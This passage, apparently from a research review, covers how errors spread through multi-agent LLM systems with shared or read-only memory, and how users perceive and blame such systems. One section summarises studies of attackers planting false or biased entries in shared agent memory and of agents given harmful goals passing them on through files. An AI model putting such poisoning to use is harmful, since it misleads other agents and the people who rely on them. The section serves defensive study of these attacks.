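To measure the spread, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first component's instructions in six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, every component ended up relying on the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer. When they fitted the model to four ways of connecting components, δ was never above 0.025, so components almost never dropped the error once they had accepted it.

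Errors spread much further when they began with the coordinator than when they began with a helper. In LangGraph, a coordinator's error reached all components, while a helper's error reached 9.7% of them. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A coordinator can stop a helper's error before others read it, but it also sends its own errors to everyone.

These results may be close to a worst case, because models are trained to follow their instructions and have less reason to defer to another component's report. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that had not been planted. They ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, and each component read the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three components, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in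 the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because later components removed some true claims along with the doubtful ones.

The two studies can both be right. A component can often check general knowledge against what it learned in training, but training provides little information about a particular project's data source or an obscure firm's revenue. The searcher's misreading is more like the outdated notice in this respect. In both studies, components passed text to one another, so neither study shows what would happen if components could overwrite one another's entries.

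### What "17.2 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent components amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures are estimates of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in execution records, so they don't mean that a system makes 17.2 times as many mistakes.

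Kim and colleagues report a much smaller ratio of error rates, about 1.1 to 1.3. One component working alone failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a system that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9 (1 / 0.534). The average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent components and 1.01 for central coordination.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents the larger figures alongside a simple model in which n components each handle a separate subtask. If each fails independently with probability p and one failure ruins the result, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the failure rate of one component. The model gives a probability of failure, so measurements of extra work can't confirm it.

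Kim and colleagues' study still provides useful evidence about checking. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and token budgets. The independent components exchanged nothing, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them, so one component's error could spoil the result but couldn't spread to another component. The table shows how often four kinds of error occurred, where the researchers report the figure.

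| Kind of error | One component alone | Independent | Central coordinator | Debate between peers | Coordinator and peer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | Not stated |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out known context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | Not stated |
| Failed coordination | Does not apply | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

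A coordinator or a debate reduced the first three kinds of error, but combining a coordinator with messages between peers increased numerical errors and coordination failures, so more communication doesn't always improve checking. The arrangements differ in who reads and checks what, but they all pass messages, so the study doesn't show how overwriting affects errors.

### Noticing that two sources disagree

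A contradiction is often the only visible sign of an error, and a component can notice it only if both claims reach its context window. The study of planted contradictions in business documents tested how dividing the reading affects this. Zhang and colleagues gave three models 11 document reviews under three rules, with about the same spending on each:

| Rule | Components found both claims | The lead had both claims | The report flagged the conflict |
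|---|---|---|---|
| One component does all the work | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| The lead may use helpers and also read | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Helpers do all the reading, each in its own part of the files | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

The design that required helpers to do the reading found the most evidence but detected the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss occurred in the helpers' reports.

The result depended on whether the same helper had read both conflicting claims. When one helper had read both, the system with compulsory helpers flagged 34.2% of conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single component working alone on the same cases. When the claims were split between helpers, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single component. Even when both claims reached the lead, the system flagged only 17.1% of conflicts between claims from different contributors.

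Letting components read some of the same material therefore seems useful for catching errors, although more of them may then read a false claim. The compulsory rule required delegation, divided the documents and barred the lead from reading them all at once, so Zhang and colleagues can't say which of these did the harm. They didn't use any of the three rules to test whether overwriting matters.

### When a correction reaches its readers

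Suppose the eight components read the false entry one after another, and a checker corrects it after the fifth has read it. By then the entry has misled 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 components on average. In a shared store, one edit corrects the entry for the remaining three, which prevents another 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 from being misled on average. With read-only artifacts, the correction protects only the components that open the new version. If each of the three does so with probability v, the correction prevents an average of 2.1 × v from being misled.

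Shared mutable memory does better whenever v is less than 1. v can fall below 1 when a message still names the old artifact, or when a search returns both versions as current, which is one of the failures Margalit and colleagues tried to prevent. If the software always directs readers to the latest version, v is 1 and the designs do equally well.

Neither design repairs the 3.5 conclusions that components have already drawn. Somebody has to find and redo the outputs that depend on the false entry. If artifacts have labels that list their inputs, five of the eight outputs list the old version, and the system can rerun just those. If a store's labels list the entry without its version, the system can't tell which outputs used the old version, so it has to rerun all eight, including three that were correct. Adding the version to the store's labels would remove this difference.

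*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fixed entries don't have to slow down corrections. In DeLM, the paper's system for programming tasks, components share an append-only log without a coordinator. A component that finds a defect in another's work adds a failure report, and the correction follows as a new entry. Each time a component reads the log, it sees only the entries added since its last read, which makes a correction hard to overlook.

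Components copied shared files 5,237 times across 720 records of their work. In 80.3% of the records, a component later copied a revised version of a file it already had. The revisions include improvements as well as corrections, so this figure measures how well components kept up with changes in general. A component still has to decide when to read the log, and copying a better file doesn't undo decisions based on the old one.

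Wide reading may also have lowered accuracy in DeLM. When Mao and colleagues went from two components to four on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done with typed commands, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.7% with GPT-6 Astra and from 93.3% to 89.2% with Claude Opus 5.5. They suggest that each component took more of its solution from the others, so one defect could spoil several submissions. The decline could be due to chance, because the test had only ten tasks and Claude did slightly better with four components on another benchmark.

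A correction can also miss a copy of the error. *CoAgent* (2026) gives an example in which one component is replacing a faulty software image, the packaged program that a service runs. Meanwhile, a second component reads the faulty image's name from the shared state and starts a new trial service with it. The first component misses the new service because it has already listed the services it needs to fix. A single-writer rule would not help, because the two components never write to the same entry, but a record of what the second component had read could be used to find the copy.

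### Correcting early or late

An error that is corrected later has had more time to spread to other work. Xie and colleagues corrected an error at different steps of a software project and counted the rounds of output it had already affected. The count was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. It would rise with delay even if components accepted every late correction immediately, so it measures how much work needs repair, not whether components resist correction.

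*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested timing more directly, although with only one component. The component answered questions using an append-only store and added its answers to the same store, so its errors could return as evidence. In one set of 220 runs, 90% of the records were false at the start. By the end, the store was mostly false in 173 runs and mostly true in 39, with few in between, so an average over all the runs would describe almost none of them.

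The researchers then added a fixed number of verified records at different times. The store ended up mostly false in 20% to 40% of these runs, depending on the timing, compared with 47% of control runs. Earlier additions worked better. This comparison used few runs, and the control rate was much higher in a larger sample, but the order stayed the same with 220 runs for each version.

A filter that admitted only entries consistent with the store made the problem worse, because most of the records were false and the filter favored more of them. Labels showing where records came from helped only if they happened to distinguish true records from false ones. A developer who wants to protect a shared store therefore has to compare new entries with something outside it.

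*ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a check of that kind, which tests whether the source material supports a new entry. Ranking entries by relevance or age can't replace this check, because a false graduation date is as relevant and as recent as the true one. In experiments without the check, where half of the stored facts were deliberately false, answers had F1 scores between 0.227 and 0.474 out of 1.

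Chen and colleagues point out that wrong entries can be removed from a store that allows replacement. Its share of errors may then level off, as in the calculation about repeated edits. An append-only store can only dilute its errors, unless the software marks them as superseded and stops showing them to components. Chen and colleagues randomly chose which records the component read. Choosing them by similarity to the question changed the share of mostly false runs by 50 percentage points, so their figures may not carry over to other memory systems.

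### Deliberately planted entries

An attacker can plant a false entry, which can then spread wherever components read one another's output. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes spread through messages, shared stores and files. In one simulation it covers, harmful content spread through chats between random pairs of components, in populations of up to a million. In another study, researchers gave components harmful goals and disabled the memory system, and some components passed the goals on in shared files. Removing shared memory therefore doesn't necessarily stop the spread.

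*Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that biased records of past work in a shared store affected later components even when they made up only 20% of the records. The bias spread mainly through the content of the records and less through how the software selected them. The effect did not appear in every system tested.

If a planted entry were read-only, components could not alter it, so its false content would remain. An editable store would let a component remove the entry, but it would also let an attacker who controlled a component replace true entries. A single-writer rule would limit the attacker to replacing entries that component owns.

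### Failures that developers report

Most failures in everyday systems have ordinary causes. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways such systems fail. Kim and colleagues summarize them in three groups: problems in specifying the task, misalignment between components, and failures of verification. The taxonomy classifies what went wrong, but the same kind of failure can occur under either design. For example, a helper can leave out an important figure whether it is writing an artifact or an entry in a shared store.

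In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied 944 reports from developers and users about problems in multi-agent systems, selected from 22,848 closed reports across 21 popular projects. Orchestration and execution problems were the most common. The most frequent causes were in the workflow, tool connections, and memory.

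Memory clearly causes trouble in practice, but these categories don't separate memory stores that components can overwrite from those they can't. The reports also overrepresent failures that people notice. In one, a coordinator sent structured data to a component that expected plain text, and the software raised an error. A false revenue figure in the right format would raise no error, so it might go unreported.

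### Separating reading from overwriting

Few of these studies vary one property while keeping the other fixed:

| Study | What differed in reading | What differed in writing |
|---|---|---|
| *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* | Shared or private store | Nothing intended, since the interface was the same |
| Khan | Components had to reread after a rejected change | Free overwriting or version checks |
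| *PatchBoard* | Limited or full view of the memory | Validated or freer changes |
| Kim and colleagues | Who received messages and who checked them | Overwriting not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who could open which documents | Overwriting not tested |

The comparison of LbMAS with its rivals, described earlier, has the same problem.

The experiment proposed earlier for testing traceability could also separate the effects of the two properties if it included four versions of one system. Components would read everything in two versions and only the previous component's output in the other two. In each pair, one version would have editable entries and the other would have read-only entries, with software that always points to the newest version of an entry. Researchers would then count how many components accepted the planted error, measure how long the correction took to reach each later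 reader, and count the wrong conclusions that remained at the end.

If the simple model is right, letting components read more widely should lead more of them to accept the false figure, while permission to overwrite should make no difference until an entry is edited. To test the case where overwriting is likely to do the most harm, the checker should replace a true figure with a false one in some runs.

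## When do observers take the system for a single agent?

People who learn that the revenue report was wrong might say "the AI" misread the accounts, although only the searcher did. Calling all four components "the AI" raises two separate questions: whether they are a single agent, and whether people perceive them as one.

*Anchoring Distributed Agency*, by Boer and Sileno, distinguishes an external view of a system, as one unit acting in its surroundings, from an internal view of its interacting parts. One of its examples is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Viewers saw one contestant, but within Watson, separate question-answering programs competed to produce the highest-scoring answer. The software around today's language models can also have many components behind one interface.

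### What would make the system a single agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts an entity as an intentional agent if taking the intentional stance toward it makes its behavior "usefully and voluminously predictable". Taking this stance means treating the entity as if it had beliefs and goals, then predicting that it will act on them sensibly. Boer and Sileno give the example of a child walking toward a bowl of sweets. An observer could study the child's physiology, or could predict the child's behavior by assuming that the child wants sweets and believes there are some in the bowl. Predictions of the second kind fail more often than predictions from physics, but they take far less effort. People meet Dennett's criterion, but volcanoes don't, because physical laws explain them better.

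Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) applied this kind of reasoning to organizations, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* extends it to AI. According to List, an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both.

List argues that some groups meet these conditions. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as an actor with goals, and they can't make sense of firms' behavior otherwise. List reasons that if an explanation can't do without a property, people are provisionally justified in believing the property is real. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. Workers on strike don't necessarily form a group agent either, even though they act together. A firm whose members disagree can still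 qualify, as long as explaining what it does requires treating it as an agent. Not everyone accepts that such groups exist as agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronize their intentions.

The test gives a mixed result for the revenue system. For the first three steps, an observer could predict the system's output by assuming that it believes revenue was $4.2 million and wants to report the growth rate. After the checker's correction, no single belief fits, because the corrected entry lists revenue as $2.4 million but the claim that revenue more than doubled is still in the report. The observer would now do better to consider each component separately.

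This happens in both the read-only version and the shared store, because nobody reruns the analyst and the writer after a correction in either one. If the software reran them after every correction, one set of beliefs would again explain the whole output. On this test, whether corrections reach everything that depends on them matters more than whether components can overwrite entries.

### Capable systems made of separate services

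In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether highly capable AI needs to be a single agent. He argued that developers could provide AI capabilities as services, each of which performs a bounded task and delivers a result. Services could also develop new services, so a collection of them could keep gaining abilities without becoming one agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

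The revenue system could work this way. The searcher would return figures, the analyst would return a rate, and neither would need any aim beyond its own task. But Drexler's argument concerns what developers could build, and they may prefer a system that accepts a broad goal and decides for itself how to pursue it. A collection of services could also pass Dennett's test and so count as a single agent. If a coordinator keeps calling services until it reaches a goal, an observer may predict the whole system most easily by attributing that goal to it.

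### Consistent components with inconsistent conclusions

An agent's beliefs also need to be reasonably consistent, or they predict nothing. A group can fail to meet this requirement even if every member is consistent. Suppose the searcher, the analyst and the checker vote on whether the firm's growth is strong, whether it will last, and whether both are true:

| | Growth is strong | Growth will last | Growth is strong and will last |
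|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst | Yes | No | No |
| Checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each component's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects their conjunction. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

It needn't be rare. Suppose each of the three components accepts each premise with probability a, and all these judgments are independent. The dilemma arises only when one component accepts both premises, another accepts only the first and the remaining one accepts only the second. They can take these positions in six ways, so the probability is

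6 × a² × a(1 − a) × a(1 − a) = 6a⁴(1 − a)².

This is about 9% when a is 0.5 and reaches its maximum of about 13% when a is 2/3. Components that run on the same model will probably agree more often, which would make the dilemma rarer.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such results if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives all voters equal weight, and treats all propositions in the same way. A system can avoid them by giving up the last condition. It might vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. In the example, it would then conclude that growth is strong and will last, although two of the three components disagree. Or it might vote only on the conclusion and reject it, without determining which premise is false.

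### What a shared store does to the disagreement

If the three components post their judgments in a shared store, the outcome depends on which entries each component may write. When each has its own entries, all nine judgments remain, and any reader can see the disagreement.

Now suppose the store has only one entry for each question, and every component may overwrite it. The answers will be yes to all three questions if the searcher writes last, and yes, no and no if the analyst does. Either set of answers is consistent, but only because it is the opinion of one component. Overwriting hides the disagreement without resolving it. Similarly, in Khan's experiment, lost updates removed some contradictions along with most of the work.

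The store could also hold the majority's answer to each question. The contradiction would then be in the store, and a program could flag it by checking whether the answer about the conjunction follows from the other two.

The disagreement could disappear if components read one another's entries and respond to the reasons in them. The checker might read the searcher's evidence that growth is strong and change its vote, which would make all the majority answers yes. But components can also agree by copying. Boer and Sileno argue that a component asked to verify another's work will tend to defend it if both run on the same model and read the same material. They recommend giving the verifier only part of the other component's information.

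Developers who want the system to give consistent answers therefore need a rule for combining judgments, whichever kind of store they use. Read-only artifacts or an append-only log can keep the individual judgments alongside the combined result. An investigator could then tell whether most of the components supported the system's conclusion or whether it followed from the voting rule.

### Several voices from one model call

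Users usually see only the interface, which may present one character or several regardless of how the system works behind it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) calls a system multi-persona if it presents several characters to the user, and multi-agent if several processes divide the work. The personas usually run on the same model and may share context and memory.

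Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, varied the number of agents participants saw while keeping nearly everything behind the interface the same. They recruited 150 people and analyzed data from 140. Each participant described a distressing personal problem and discussed it with either one AI agent or two, labeled "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". In the two-agent version, a single GPT-4o call wrote both agents' messages, and the software then displayed them separately.

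Participants rated support from two agents at 5.39 on a seven-point scale and support from one agent at 4.83. They also felt more connected to the two agents but didn't find them significantly more trustworthy. The analysis treats 262 conversations as independent observations, but most participants contributed two, so the difference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. The instructions for two agents also asked for a realistic group chat, which may have changed the content of the messages. In a second experiment, with 137 people, going from two agents to three or four made no significant difference.

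Two labels were apparently enough to make the conversation feel different, even without a second component. But Hu and colleagues didn't ask participants how many separate systems they thought they were talking to, so the study doesn't show that anyone believed there were two.

### Agreement as pressure, but not as evidence

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, varied the number of AI agents and kept their arguments the same. They analyzed data from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments, while multiple agents divided the arguments among themselves and presented them in the same order. A separate host character also guided the conversation in every version.

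When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three agents moved toward the agents' view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one agent moved away from it by 0.16 points. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that some people may have resisted because five opponents felt like too much pressure.

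People reported more pressure to agree from larger groups. Participants rated how much they felt they had to agree on a seven-point scale. Those with five agents averaged 3.83 on self-driving cars and 3.72 on video games, compared with 3.13 and 2.92 for those with one. One participant compared five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Participants with five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, and the younger ones among them tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

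The number of agents had no significant effect on how much participants treated the agents' opinions as information about the topic, though with about 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Song and colleagues suggest that people may think AI agents all draw on the same system or data, which would make agreement among them seem like repetition from one source rather than independent confirmation. They did not measure whether participants thought this.

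If the explanation is right, participants perceived several social actors and one source of information at the same time. Researchers studying whether people see a system as a single agent would therefore have to ask about both.

### A team that shares one conversation

Unlike the Hu and Song experiments, *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) studied characters with separate jobs. Its system, MultiColleagues, lets a user choose several AI colleagues with different professions, such as a market analyst and a system architect, and develop ideas with them. Twenty people used both MultiColleagues and ChatGPT, in varying order, on a problem they chose. Both systems ran on GPT-4o.

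On a seven-point scale, participants rated MultiColleagues 5.75 and ChatGPT 5.05 for feeling like a teammate. They also wrote about twice as many words to MultiColleagues. One participant reported forgetting that the colleagues were AI, but described ChatGPT as "just a tool". However, MultiColleagues also had shorter replies, a facilitator and a button for switching between exploring ideas and narrowing them down, any of which could have contributed to these results.

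Components that read the same text don't necessarily look like one agent. Each time a colleague in MultiColleagues speaks, the software gives it the whole conversation so far, with older messages condensed into summaries. All the colleagues therefore read nearly the same text, yet users described them as a team of specialists.

*Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) reports a similar preference. Users rated a chat with several agents higher than a baseline system on all three questions about social presence and trust. On one question, the multi-agent chat averaged 3.33 and the baseline 1.42. The researchers attribute this preference largely to the agents' identities, professional profiles and expertise, which users could see.

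### Minds in groups and minds in members

Psychologists have studied the same kind of perception with human groups. In one experiment, 62 people read descriptions of 12 student clubs. Some descriptions made a club sound close-knit, with members who came from the same town, lived in the same house and performed together. Others made the members sound varied and scattered. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much each club and its average member had a mind. They saw less mind in the members when they saw more in the group. Close-knit clubs scored 4.48 and their average member 5.43, while loosely connected clubs scored 3.15 and their average member 6.05.

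Wording alone can apparently shift observers' attention between a group and its members. *The Paradox of Group Mind* suggests that observers may see little mind in "a group of people" but more in "people in a group". According to *Lost in the Crowd*, observers who see a group as one unit pay little attention to differences between its members and generalize more from past experience with a single member.

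If people treat AI systems the same way, a user who catches one error by the searcher may also trust the checker less. However, the members of a student club have minds, and people may not assume that components do. Even people who know a system's parts well can speak of it as one actor. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident did this when they described what "the board" had achieved.

### How memory could affect appearance

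None of the experiments with AI systems varied how components stored information, so any link between memory design and how observers perceive the system is an inference. The link could work in at least three ways.

One is through the voice that users hear. If the writer composes every reply, users meet one character, whatever the other components do. This works with either kind of store:

| | User sees one voice | User sees several voices |
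|---|---|---|
| Components pass read-only artifacts | A writer turns the files into one report | The interface shows each file under its author's name |
| Components share a memory | One component answers every question from the store | Several characters answer from the same conversation, as in MultiColleagues |

Memory of the user might have a stronger effect. Suppose a customer describes a fault to a diagnostic component, and the refund component later mentions the fault without having asked about it. The customer may conclude that both replies came from the same agent. The refund component only needs to read what the customer said, so a read-only transcript would work as well as a shared store. But the customer might instead conclude that two agents are sharing notes, as patients do when a nurse and a doctor have read the same file.

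Consistency over time could matter too, and it might depend on whether components can overwrite what is in the store. If they can, all of them may give the new revenue figure on Tuesday, and none may be able to explain why Monday's answer was different. To the user, this could look like one agent that changes its mind without noticing. With supersession or read-only artifacts, the system could report that the checker had corrected the searcher's figure, which would reveal at least two components. It could also report the correction in the first person, as a single agent admitting a mistake. A system can also seem inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its store. For example, Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that a model's assigned persona can drift noticeably within about eight turns of a conversation.

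### Isolating the effect of memory

If two systems show users the same words, users can't tell how the systems' memories differ. An experiment on memory design therefore has to include situations where the designs lead to different replies. Participants could use a system over several sessions, give one component a fact that another needs later, and see a figure that a checker corrects between sessions.

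Researchers would compare four versions of the system. Two would use read-only artifacts and two would use an editable store. In each pair, one version would have a single voice and the other several named voices. The model, instructions and tasks would stay the same, and every component could read everything. Testing the effect of sharing what the user said would require further versions in which each component can read only its own conversations with the user.

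After the sessions, participants would say how many separate actors they thought they had dealt with, and whether those actors drew on the same information. They would also predict how the system would respond to a new request, since Dennett's test is based on prediction.

The study would need more people than those described above. Ratings of support in Hu and colleagues' first experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If ratings vary as much here, detecting a difference of half a point between the two kinds of memory, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about

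2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.6² / 0.5² ≈ 160

people for each kind, or 320 in total. Showing that the effect of memory depends on the number of voices would take more.

If the memory designs led to different ratings, researchers could remove every mention of a correction from the recorded conversations and show them to new participants. If the difference disappeared, it probably came from the way the systems handled corrections.

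### Asking which component made a claim

When a system answers in a single voice, users find it harder to direct a question to the right component. In interviews, several participants in the MultiColleagues study said that named colleagues helped them follow up on ideas. One said that he knew where to turn when he wanted to go deeper: "I clearly know which one to talk to". ChatGPT, by contrast, merged all the perspectives into one answer, which made individual contributions harder to trace, although some participants preferred its more complete coverage.

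In the revenue example, a user who sees only the final report might ask where "more than doubled" came from. The question would probably go to the writer, which received only the growth rate. Its answer could attribute the 110% to the analyst but couldn't explain the searcher's misreading. The answer might also include a plausible but made-up source, and the user would have no way to tell.

Names on the screen don't solve this problem by themselves. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a participant could ask Agent 2 why it had said something, but there was no separate Agent 2 to give its own reasons. In a long MultiColleagues session, an agent that is asked about an early remark may have only a summary of it. The participants' comments show that names helped them navigate the conversation, but Quan and colleagues didn't test whether the agents could accurately explain where their claims came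 from.

A system can speak with one voice and still let users find out who made a claim, provided its records are good and the interface gives access to them. The interface could show the author and current status beside each claim, with links to the versions of the inputs that the author used. For this information to be reliable, the software has to look it up in the records.

### Whom people blame

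Users may assign blame long before an analyst has traced the failure to a component and a step. The experiment with student clubs suggests that people hold both a group and its members more responsible when the group seems unified. Participants held close-knit clubs more responsible for the club's actions than loosely connected ones (5.16 compared with 3.89), and did the same for the average member (4.49 compared with 3.38).

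For AI systems, this only suggests what researchers might find. The experiments by Song, Hu, Quan and their colleagues measured influence, support and collaboration, but not blame. A user who sees one voice might blame the whole system for the searcher's misreading, while a user who sees four names might blame the writer, whose name is on the false sentence, even though the writer accurately described the figure it received.

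Whether a system deserves blame is separate from whether people blame it. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organized groups can be responsible for what they do, and that this responsibility isn't reducible to that of their members. Recognizing group responsibility could help when a group causes harm that its members' individual responsibility doesn't fully account for. To be responsible, a group must qualify as a moral agent as well as an intentional one.

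List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill the gap in liability only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

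Boer and Sileno point out that the law places obligations on the companies that provide and deploy an AI system, however many components it has. These obligations don't depend on settling this debate. The firm in the revenue example could therefore complain to the company that runs the system without knowing whether the searcher or the writer was at fault. The company would still need to find out which one was, because correcting the writer would not stop the searcher from misreading the next set of accounts.
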